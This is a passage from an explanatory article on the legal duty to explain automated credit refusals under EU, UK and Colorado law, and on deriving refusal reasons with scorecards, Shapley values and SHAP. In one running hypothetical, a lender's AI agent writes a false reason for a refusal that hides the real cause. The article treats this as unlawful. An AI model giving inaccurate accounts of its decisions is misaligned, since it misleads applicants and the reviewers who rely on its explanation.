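CK did not get everything the Vienna court's expert recommended. The expert wanted her to have the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of the scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. The CJEU did not make this list a minimum requirement. CK can check whether the company's data about her are correct, but she has no general right to the material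 she would need to test the explanation.

### Who can look behind a trade secret

A regulator or court may be able to test the explanation for the applicant. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh each case individually.

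A lender might want to keep its 45% debt limit secret, for example, because applicants who knew it could adjust the income they state. The regulator might agree and still require the lender to disclose the income figure it used. The GDPR also lets regulators demand any information they need from a company and binds their staff to professional secrecy. A regulator could therefore ask for the agent's log and compare it with the explanation. But enforcement can be slow. CK won her first ruling more than five years before the CJEU explained what it required, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

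### The example under European and American rules

Under either system, giving "insufficient length of credit history" as the reason for a refusal is unlawful if it is untrue. The systems differ more when the reason is true but brief.

| | Regulation B | Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | People and businesses, whatever method the lender used | Individuals, if the decision was solely automated |
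| How they get an explanation | The lender sends the reasons or an offer to give them | The person asks, though the lender gives general information in advance |
| What it covers | The specific principal reasons | How the lender used the person's data to reach the result |
| How a factor counted | The lender need not explain | The lender must explain enough for the person to contest the decision |
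| Human review | Not required | Available on request |

If the debt-to-income ratio really was the cause of the refusal, an American lender could write only "excessive obligations in relation to income." A European lender would have to explain more, perhaps: "We compared your monthly debt payments of €1,954, including the new loan, with the €3,900 that reaches your bank account each month. You had told us that you earn €4,600. With an income of €4,342 or more, you would have been within our normal limit."

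An applicant who read this would have a good chance of noticing that the lender had used take-home pay, and could then ask an employee to correct it. The last sentence of the European version accurately describes the lender's policy, but it doesn't mean the agent would have approved the loan, since the overdrafts or the employment gap might still have led to a refusal.

The European explanation requires a lender to know more about how it reached its decision, and to give more detail about the applicant's own data, than Regulation B does. But an American lender must notify the applicant of every refusal, including those that an underwriter made alone, while a European applicant has to know that the decision was automated and ask about it. Many people who get a polite refusal probably never ask. An applicant who does is better off in Europe, provided the explanation is true. The three sentences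 above are clear and detailed, but they would be wrong if the overdrafts were the real cause.

### Whether technical explanations are good enough

Lenders and their vendors often explain a model with software that estimates how much each input contributed to the result. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes several papers published that year that question whether such tools can meet the legal standard. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed the academic literature meant to connect law and explainable AI and found that most of it fails to do so. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argue on mathematical grounds that people cannot use the most popular methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong.

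The example makes the last claim plausible. A tool that worked perfectly might identify the income figure as the main cause of the refusal, but it would not report that the figure was take-home pay, because nothing in the calculation shows that. The tool describes how the system used its inputs, and the mistake was choosing the wrong input.

The European right is still useful. The CJEU required an explanation that lets the applicant understand and contest the decision, not one that proves it wrong. The applicant often knows things the lender doesn't, such as what the deposits in their own account are, so an explanation that names the €3,900 and its source can help them find an error that no software would.

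SmarterArticles warns that companies will send explanations that are "technically correct, legally defensible and almost useless". I doubt that such explanations would be legally defensible, because the CJEU's reasoning suggests that an explanation is unlawful if it is too useless to help the recipient contest the decision. A chart showing that "income" counted for 40% and "account behavior" for 25% would probably fail this test. The practical danger is that a company sends the chart anyway and nobody challenges it.

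Górski's paper also raises the problem that the GDPR right applies only to "solely" automated decisions, while a newer EU directive on consumer credit gives applicants a right to an explanation whenever automated processing is "involved". That lower threshold would cover many of the agents that now assist underwriters.

### Proposals to change Article 22

As of early December 2026, the EU has not amended Article 22, but a change is under negotiation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, called the proposed change to Article 22 an attempt to weaken a key safeguard and welcomed its removal from an early draft by the member states.

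Part of the idea seems to have survived in a later draft. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated June 22, has a recital on the contract exception that would let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would remove the difficulty over "necessary" and make it much easier for a lender to let an agent refuse applicants on its own. The recital concerns only the test of necessity and doesn't remove the applicant's right to human intervention or to an explanation.

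The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lexie White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they now have to negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission. Two weeks earlier, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the groups in the Parliament still disagreed widely. On November 17, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as "planned" on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

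The heads of the EU's governments asked in March for a deal on all such packages before the end of 2026. Until the new law is adopted and takes effect, a lender that relies on the contract exception has to show that its automated refusals are necessary under the existing text.

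## Newer duties to explain and review in the EU, the UK and Colorado

Article 22 does not cover applicants whose file a person really reviewed, and most credit agents that lenders have described publicly work alongside an underwriter. The EU and Colorado have since passed laws that apply even when AI only contributes to a refusal. The UK kept the narrower scope and made fully automated refusals easier to justify.

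### The EU's new consumer credit rules

The EU's second Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, has applied since November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including the €12,000 loan in the example and the small and interest-free loans that the 2008 directive left out. It does not cover mortgages or business loans.

Article 18 requires lenders to assess whether a consumer can repay, and it gives the consumer extra rights if the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is not the sole basis for the assessment. For example, an agent that adds up the applicant's deposits and passes the total to an underwriter would trigger these rights, however carefully the underwriter then reads the file.

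A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also disclose that and explain how to get a human assessment and contest the decision. It doesn't have to volunteer its reasons. But if the refusal is based on a search of a credit database, the lender must give the result of the search, identify the database and list the categories of data it considered.

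If an applicant asks for more information, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The applicant can also give their own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the refusal. The directive makes the explanation part of a right to human intervention, so a lender that lets its agent answer these requests alone would probably not comply. The directive sets no deadline for the answer.

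The duty to explain effects is hard to meet when an agent makes the credit decision. A lender could truthfully tell the applicant that its agent read the credit report, the bank data and the letter without explaining how any of them affected the outcome. To explain their effects, the lender would need to know whether the agent would still have refused if the income had been €4,600. This requirement is close to the causal reading of Regulation B.

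Article 18 also restricts what the agent may read. The lender must use relevant and accurate information and verify it where necessary. It may not use health data, even with the applicant's explicit consent, which the GDPR accepts, and it may not use social networks as a source. The lender should therefore remove any mention of illness from the applicant's letter before the language model reads it, and block social media if the agent can search the web. Verification might also have prevented the mistake in the example, since a pay slip would explain the €700 gap between the form and the deposits.

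EU countries had until November 20, 2025 to pass national laws implementing the directive. France issued an ordinance in September 2025, but several countries, including Spain, missed the deadline. Where a country has no such law in force, a refused applicant generally cannot enforce the directive against a private lender. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the GDPR applies regardless.

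### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. This includes AI agents that make credit decisions. The act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and assessing someone's finances to predict repayment is profiling.

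The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. A lender that uses one must assign competent staff to that oversight, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses such a system. These duties would help preserve the evidence of why an agent refused someone, but they don't entitle that person to a new review.

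Article 86 gives the person a right to an explanation when a lender bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the lender must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when an underwriter is involved, and the article sets no deadline for the lender to respond.

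Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. For the €12,000 loan, the consumer credit directive requires an explanation of the assessment and its effects on the decision, so Article 86 should add little. An applicant might argue that the "main elements of the decision" include something the directive leaves out, such as a policy rule that an underwriter applied after the assessment.

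The right matters more for loans that the directive doesn't cover. If a bank refuses a mortgage after an underwriter has really considered an agent's recommendation, Article 22 doesn't apply either. The EU's mortgage rules require the bank to report the refusal and any automated basis for it, but not to explain it. Article 86 would give the applicant a right to an explanation. It would also help a self-employed person who applies for a business loan in their own name.

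The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the high-risk requirements for credit and the other listed uses to December 2, 2027. For an applicant, the more cautious reading is that the Article 86 right also begins in December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the article that classifies them is in the postponed chapter. Article 86 itself is in a different chapter, so one could argue that it already applies.

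Some lenders may have more time to comply, because the act generally covers a high-risk system that was in use before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterward. A bank could run the same scoring model for years, but it will probably replace the language model in its agent much sooner, which might count as a significant design change.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

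The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on February 5, 2026. A UK lender can now usually rely on its own legitimate interests for an automated refusal and no longer needs to fit it into one of Article 22's three exceptions. The EU is debating a smaller change that would affect only the contract exception.

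The old restrictions still apply to health data and other sensitive information. A lender that bases an automated refusal even partly on such data generally needs the applicant's explicit consent. This may be the hardest part of the UK rules to satisfy when the lender uses an agent that reads letters.

The new articles cover significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether a person's involvement is meaningful, the lender must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has long distinguished real review from rubber-stamping, and in its guidance it expects reviewers to weigh the evidence and have the authority to change the result. A review by an underwriter who sees only the agent's one-line recommendation would not meet that standard.

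If nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision, the lender must give the applicant information about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The articles don't specify how much information or set a deadline. The applicant can also request their data and meaningful information about the logic involved, normally within a month. UK courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which requires an account of the procedure actually applied, but they don't have to follow it.

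The regulator's non-binding 2020 guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, recommends that a lender tell the applicant which data it used and whom to contact for a human review, as well as the reasons for its decision. In the example, that data would probably include the bank deposits. Separately, the UK's consumer credit law requires a lender that refuses credit because of information from a credit reference agency to name the agency when it tells the applicant about the refusal.

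### Which credit decisions Colorado's law covers

Colorado is about to add state duties to the federal notice. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay the new law. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave January 1 as the start date in *A view from DC*.

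The law covers lending, among other fields, and applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision about a person. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring the applicant or recommending a refusal. Zweifel-Keegan points out that a tool doesn't have to decide anything itself and that the law sets no minimum size for the business using it. California's new rules on automated decisions, which start the same day, generally apply only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making.

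A Colorado lender might fall outside the law by limiting what its agent produces, but not by adding a careful underwriter. The law excludes tools that only summarize or organize information for human review, unless they produce a score, recommendation, classification or other inference that materially influences the decision. An agent that lists the applicant's deposits may be exempt, but one that decides which deposits are wages and reports a monthly income probably isn't, because it is classifying them. A language model that only writes the notice seems to be exempt, because the law treats communicating a decision as a routine task.

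The law also excludes fraud prevention. A lender could call the agent's comparison of the $4,600 on the form with the $3,900 in deposits a fraud check, but that argument should fail if the lender used the lower income to calculate whether the applicant could afford the loan.

### What a Colorado lender must disclose

Before using such a system, the lender must tell people about it. A prominent public notice near the point of application, such as a link on the form, is enough.

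The lender must send a plain-language disclosure within 30 days of the decision to refuse credit. The disclosure must describe the decision and the system's part in it, and explain the applicant's rights. It must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The version number matters if the lender has since replaced the language model. The lender must provide these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information.

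Many lenders will want to use their federal notice to meet Colorado's disclosure requirements. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* describes a "limited disclosure safe harbor" for lenders that send notices under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But under the Colorado General Assembly's text, the federal notice is enough only if it also satisfies Colorado's requirements. An ordinary notice doesn't, because it mentions neither the agent nor the right to human review. The lender can add the missing information to the federal notice or send it separately. AFSA, a trade group for consumer lenders, wrote in a September 2026 comment letter that even sending a separate disclosure would mean changing its members' systems and training their staff.

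Colorado's law may also require a disclosure when Regulation B does not. In the example, if the agent offers $6,500 on March 2, 2027 and the applicant accepts, there is no adverse action under federal law. Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome includes a decision that "materially reduces or restricts" access to a service, and an offer of about half the requested amount could fit that definition. If so, the lender would owe the disclosure by April 1. If the applicant ignored the offer, Regulation B would allow the lender to wait until May 31 to send a notice, but Colorado's deadline would still be April 1.

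### The Colorado rules on reasons

The legislature left the details to the state attorney general, whose department published draft rules on August 11. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) went further than the statute, which doesn't expressly mention principal reasons. The department revised the draft in October and has since adopted final rules, so the August draft may differ from what lenders must now do.

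The August draft required lenders to disclose the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a reason was an inference, the lender had to identify the inference and the data behind it. If a reason was a score, the lender had to disclose the score. The lender also had to disclose any factor that caused an automatic denial.

Under the proposed state regulation, a lender that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the system's influence would not comply with the law. The CFPB took a similar position in its 2022 circular, which it later withdrew.

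However, the draft largely required little more of lenders that refuse loans. In its personal-loan example, a creditor that had sent a proper federal notice only had to add instructions for getting more information and an explanation of the applicant's rights. The stricter rules on reasons applied where no federal notice covered the decision, such as when a bank used an automated system to send a credit card debt to collections. Refused applicants would therefore still have relied mainly on Regulation B for accurate reasons.

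Under one example in the Colorado draft, "credit score and length of employment" counted as specific enough reasons. A lender that copied "credit score" into its federal notice could break federal law, because Regulation B does not let a lender cite a failure to reach a qualifying score as its reason.

PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported the adoption of the final rules on December 2. The rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, which the August definition of lending did not name, and set out when a company can decline a request for human review.

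### Correcting data and asking for a person

After an adverse outcome, the applicant can ask a Colorado lender how to obtain their personal data and correct anything factually wrong or materially inaccurate. The statute requires the lender to disclose the types and sources of data on request, and to give instructions for requesting the data itself. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), in American Banker, summarizes this more broadly as a duty to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan.

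The right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so the applicant in the example could not demand a change to the 8.1% default estimate. They could challenge the $3,900 figure, but as with a federal dispute, that would not help if the figure is right and the agent misread it.

A human reviewer could fix that, and the applicant can request a review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, which may be difficult when an agent made the decision. If the only account of those factors is the false reason the model wrote, the reviewer might spend the whole review looking at the applicant's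 credit history.

The statute sets no deadline for the review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft required lenders to offer at least two ways to request a review, but how many people get one could still depend on the words "commercially reasonable". A lender might argue that reviewing a refused $500 loan would cost more than the loan would earn, but that argument is much weaker for a $12,000 loan.

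### Banks and enforcement in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act would have treated many banks and credit unions as compliant if regulators already examined them under equivalent guidance. The 2026 law removed the conditional exemptions for federally regulated entities, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*. The new law keeps special treatment for insurers and some health care organizations but has no general exemption for banks.

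Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so a refused applicant cannot sue under this law over a missing disclosure. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a lender 60 days to fix a fixable violation. This doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations, which could include sending the same false explanation to thousands of people. Lenders must keep records showing compliance for at least three years, longer than the 25 months that Regulation B generally requires for consumer applications.

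The attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise is not binding. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules. That request is reasonable, since lenders have about a month between the adoption of the rules and the start date. The short lead time does not excuse a false reason in a federal notice, which was already unlawful.

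### The example application under each law

Suppose the applicant applies in each place with the same figures in local currency, and the agent refuses each application without any real human involvement. None of these laws clearly requires the lender to volunteer that it used an income of 3,900 a month, so the applicant generally has to ask.

| Law | What the applicant receives | From whom | When |
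|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | The specific principal reasons, or an offer to supply them; no human review | The lender | Within 30 days of the completed application; if the notice only offers reasons, within 30 days of the request |
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | On request, how the lender used their data to reach the refusal, and a person to reconsider it | The lender, and a score supplier if the refusal drew strongly on its score | Normally within a month for the explanation; no fixed deadline for the review |
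| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Notice of the refusal, the automated processing and how to contest it; on request, an explanation and a human review | The lender, where national law is in force | Notice without delay; no EU deadline for the rest |
| AI Act Article 86 (EU) | On request, the agent's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this; no human review | The lender | Probably from December 2, 2027; no fixed deadline |
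| Articles 22A to 22D (UK) | Information about the decision, a chance to respond and human intervention | The lender | No fixed deadline; a data access request normally takes up to a month |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | In addition to the federal notice, the agent's role, how to learn its name and data sources, how to correct data, and human review where commercially reasonable | The lender | Disclosure within 30 days of a decision made on or after January 1, 2027; the rest on request |

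## Deriving reasons from a scoring model

A lender that refuses an applicant on the score alone has to identify which scored factors were mainly responsible. Simple arithmetic is enough for a points table, but a machine-learned model needs a more elaborate method. In both cases, the answer depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

### Reasons from a scorecard

A second invented applicant wants a credit card but scores too low to pass. The scorecard awards points for four factors: credit utilization (how much of their card limits a person is using), length of credit history, delinquency (late payments) and inquiries (recent checks of the credit file by other lenders). More points mean lower risk, and the pass mark is 130. The card applicant gets 20, 15, 30 and 10 points for these factors, in that order, for a total of 75.

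An applicant's total score doesn't show which factors hurt the application. An applicant might earn more points for delinquency than for any other factor, but 30 points may still be a poor result if most people get 50. The lender therefore needs a benchmark for each factor. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, it can use the average points earned by applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, or the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the benchmark become the reasons.

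| | Card applicant | Near-pass average | Gap | All-applicant average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilization | 20 | 42 | 22 | 55 | 35 |
| Length of history | 15 | 45 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Delinquency | 30 | 33 | 3 | 52 | 22 |
| Inquiries | 10 | 12 | 2 | 25 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 132 | 57 | 172 | 97 |

The card applicant's biggest problem is length of credit history when compared with people who barely passed, and utilization when compared with everyone who applied. Both calculations are correct and both methods are lawful, but they suggest different remedies. The applicant could pay down a card balance within months, but can lengthen a credit history only by waiting.

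Delinquency's share changes even more, from 5% of the gap to the near-pass group to 23% of the gap to all applicants. If the lender ignored any factor responsible for less than a tenth of the gap, the notice would mention late payments only when the benchmark was all applicants. So which reasons count as "principal" depends on the benchmark, even when the model is a simple sum.

The near-pass group seems the better choice, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* makes this argument and adds that applicants learn more about where they fell short from a benchmark close to the pass mark. Even so, fixing the top reason may not be enough for approval. Raising the card applicant's history to the near-pass average would bring the total to 105, still 25 points below the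 pass mark.

The CFPB does not require either method and accepts any other whose results are substantially similar to those of one of the two. Some lenders measure applicants against the best possible values, or something close to them. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes this as common practice. Those lenders would have to show that their results are substantially similar.

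History and utilization are the card applicant's two largest gaps on either benchmark, so a notice that names both is safe whichever one the lender uses. On a scorecard with fifteen factors, though, the choice of benchmark may determine which factors the notice lists.

### Shapley values

Many newer scoring models have no points column. A gradient-boosted model, for example, adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree may test several inputs, so high utilization might matter a lot for someone with late payments and very little for someone without them. The lender can still compare the applicant's score with that of a reference applicant, but it needs a rule for dividing the difference among the inputs.

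The usual rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In credit scoring, the inputs are the players. Nair and his colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo applied a version called Baseline Shapley to adverse action notices. It starts from the record of an approved reference applicant and switches the inputs, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. After each switch, it reruns the model and attributes the change in the score to that input.

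The credit an input gets depends on which inputs have already switched, so the method averages over every possible order. For input *k* out of *n* inputs, the Shapley value is:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs without *k*, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the others have the reference's. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when *k* switches to the applicant's value after the inputs in S have. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *k*.

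*Navigating Disagreement* includes an example model with the same four factors as the scorecard. The model measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. A short history and high utilization together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other inputs are.

If history switches before utilization, utilization gets all 4 and history gets none. If utilization switches first, history gets all 4. The two orders are equally common, so each factor gets 2. The four Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which add up to the full difference of 9.5. On a scorecard the order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are the gaps in the table.

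The best-known software for this, SHAP, usually averages over a data set instead of using one reference record. It explains the difference between a person's score and the model's average output, which resembles the CFPB's comparison with all applicants. Baseline Shapley with a reference applicant who barely passed is closer to the near-pass comparison. A lender that runs SHAP against its whole applicant pool has therefore chosen the all-applicant benchmark, perhaps without noticing.

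### From inputs to reason codes

An applicant would learn little from a model input such as "number of non-mortgage accounts 30 or more days past due, last 12 months", and a model may have hundreds of these. Lenders translate them into reason codes, short standard phrases such as "delinquent credit obligations" that each cover a group of inputs. Lenders often automate this step, but they use their own judgment to group the inputs and word the codes, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab with researchers from Stanford's business school.

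Grouping related inputs can change which reasons appear on the notice. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated accounts with ten inputs and examined an applicant whose estimated chance of default was 85.8%. Taken separately, three measures of late payment accounted for 31%, 17% and 29% of the difference from the reference, and length of credit history for 27%. On a notice with four reasons, three would have described the same problem. After the researchers merged related inputs into five groups, late payments accounted for 76% and length of history for 30%. The shares add up to more than 100% because other factors counted in the applicant's favor.

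The merged figure of 76% is not quite the sum of the three separate figures, so a lender should group its inputs before it calculates the Shapley values.

Some inputs have to be switched together because one determines another. Utilization is the card balance divided by the limit, so switching the balance alone would create a record that nobody could have. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) therefore treats balance, limit and utilization as one group. The method then identifies "revolving credit" as the problem without showing whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, so the lender still has to work that out before it writes a specific reason.

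### Where attribution goes wrong

Correlated inputs are a problem even when no formula links them. People with many late payments usually have high balances too, so switching one without the other can produce a combination that was rare or absent in the training data. The model's output for such a record is unreliable, but it is averaged with the rest. Merging correlated inputs into groups reduces the problem, but only within each group.

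Splitting a joint effect can also hide the most useful reason. In the log-odds example, a notice limited to two reasons would name delinquency (3) and inquiries (2.5). But correcting either the history or the utilization entry would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the credit bureau had the utilization wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

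Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not solve this. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and the applicant is bad on both. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. *Navigating Disagreement* treats the question as open. A lender that lists four reasons is less exposed than one that lists two, because all four factors in this example would appear.

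The benchmark matters at least as much for these models as for scorecards. Sudjianto and Burakov tested this on five simulated sets of 300,000 credit bureau records, with a gradient-boosted model that refused the riskiest 20%. For 400 refused applicants in each set, they calculated the reasons once against 50 random applicants who had just passed, and once against the 50 just-passing applicants whom the model treated as most similar to the person refused. The leading reason changed for 32% of these refused applicants.

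In the most extreme case of that kind, the applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit. The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, so utilization could not explain the refusal and delinquency was the top-ranked reason. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits, so revolving credit was the top-ranked reason. Both groups consist of people who barely passed, so the near-pass method does not determine which group to use.

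The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet length of credit history counted against them when they were compared with the random group. The researchers had built the simulation so that young files carried less risk at high utilization, and the attribution correctly reflected the model. A lender could lawfully write "length of credit history" here, but "insufficient length of credit history" would be false. A program that automatically translated the factor into the second phrase would give the applicant an untrue reason.

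Nair and his colleagues would prevent such cases by constraining the model. Where experience indicates that a factor should only ever raise or only ever lower risk, the model would have to follow that pattern throughout. They doubt that a model without such constraints can support reasonable explanations.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) draws on a 2025 theoretical result by Günther and colleagues that SHAP values are not informative without further assumptions about the kind of model.

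A Shapley value doesn't show whether a particular change would lower an applicant's estimated risk. Suppose a model's only input is utilization, and it estimates an 8% chance of default at 30% utilization and 14% at 80%. Utilization accounts for the whole six-point difference. In one such model, risk falls steadily as utilization falls. In another, it rises to 20% at 70% utilization before coming down. Paying a balance down from 80% to 70% would lower the estimated risk in the first model and raise it in the second, but the Shapley value is the same for both.

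According to *Explanation Cards*, SHAP values do become informative when a model is guaranteed to give similar people similar values. Lenders usually have no such guarantee. Constraints like those Nair and his colleagues recommend would rule out the second model above but don't provide the full guarantee.

### Tests on credit models

The most detailed comparison of commercial tools, by Blattner and her colleagues, is over three years old. The study used credit bureau records of about 650,000 people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They built several scoring models, including two complex ones with 652 inputs each, and selected 3,000 people to whom one of the models gave more than a 10% chance of default. Five companies and four open-source programs then listed the four main inputs behind each refusal.

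Nobody knew what had truly driven the refusals, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. For each refused applicant, they looked for someone with nearly the same values on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would refuse that person too. If the model would approve the similar person, something other than the named inputs must have mattered. They also changed the four inputs in the applicant's favor and measured how far the estimated risk fell.

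| Method, on the two complex models | Lookalikes approved | Refused applicants who pass after the four changes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranking the inputs that raised risk most | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Four inputs chosen at random | 33% | 2% |

LIME fits a simple linear model around one applicant and takes the reasons from that model. Its reasons were hardly better than random ones on the complex models, but it did much better on a simple model with 44 inputs.

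Some tools ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign, so a factor that had helped the applicant could appear as a reason for refusal. On the complex models, those tools identified the drivers less well than tools that considered only inputs that raised the risk.

SHAP's 13% is low partly because many of the 3,000 were far above the 10% limit and four of 652 inputs can have only a limited effect. In a separate task, companies suggested changes that might win each person approval within a year. For one of the complex models, the suggestions averaged 62 changes per person and worked for 36% of people. The four reasons on a notice can therefore be accurate even if addressing them would not be enough to reverse the decision.

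The tools often disagreed. On the complex models, two tools that used the better kind of SHAP ranking shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Sorting the inputs into 14 broad categories raised the SHAP average to 2.25, so part of the disagreement was over nearly duplicate inputs that one reason code would cover. The researchers could not test the reason codes themselves because the credit bureau had masked many of the inputs' names.

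Changing the model changed the reasons even more. The two complex models predicted default about equally well, but of the four inputs the same SHAP method identified for each, only 1.2 on average were the same. The two models may have learned different patterns, and Regulation B requires the reasons from the model the lender used, so this difference is not necessarily an error. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the project, concludes that no single tool was best for every regulatory task.

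More recent tests are narrower. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated their data from a formula for default they had written, so they could compare reasons from their trained model with reasons from the true formula. With the same reference applicants, the leading reason matched for 93% of refused applicants. It also matched in 94% to 97% of cases when they rebuilt the model with either of two other software libraries. Agreement was much better than in the FinRegLab study, probably because they compared six groups of inputs instead of 652 separate ones, all three models were of the same type, and simulated data are tidier than real credit files.

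*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examined how consistent SHAP values were across runs of a credit card default model and found that consistency depended on a variable's importance to the model. A lender therefore can't assume that the fourth reason on its notices is as dependable as the first, and should measure the consistency of each.

The stability of SHAP rankings may also depend on the type of model. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, ranked inputs by SHAP value in 30 random samples of 200 cases and measured how well the rankings agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a gradient-boosted model scored 0.99, while two neural networks, an LSTM and a Transformer, each scored about 0.5. The study used a different SHAP program for each type of model, which may explain part of the difference. It also ranked inputs across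 whole samples, not for individual applicants.

### When these reasons are good enough

For an ordinary scorecard, the CFPB's two methods are enough, provided the lender picks a benchmark in advance and keeps to it. A lender that chose the benchmark after seeing the results could decide whether to report history or utilization as the card applicant's main problem.

For a gradient-boosted model with sensible constraints and a modest number of groups, Shapley values are probably good enough to meet Regulation B's standard, because the tests suggest a careful lender can usually identify the main factors. The lender should use references close to the cutoff. The reference in Nair and colleagues' illustration had a 1.6% chance of default when the cutoff was 25%, so it compared applicants with a very safe customer rather than one the lender would only just have approved.

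The lender should also change the named factors and rerun the model, as the FinRegLab study did, and check whether a different reasonable set of references would change the list. If it would, the notice can name the leading factors from both lists, ideally in no more than four reasons. I would be much more cautious about an unconstrained neural network with hundreds of inputs, because two respectable tools may agree on fewer than half the reasons.

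### Decisions made after the score

Even perfect reasons for a score explain only the score. If the lender has an ordinary program that refuses everyone below 130, the scorecard's reasons are also the reasons for refusing the card applicant. If the agent instead passes failing applications to a language model that may make exceptions, the refusal also depends on why the model made no exception, which the scorecard's reasons don't cover.

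The applicant for the $12,000 loan passed the score, so the reasons for the adverse action can't come from it. SHAP would still produce a ranked list of factors, because it can explain any score the model returns. If length of credit history came first, the list would seem to confirm the reason the agent wrote.

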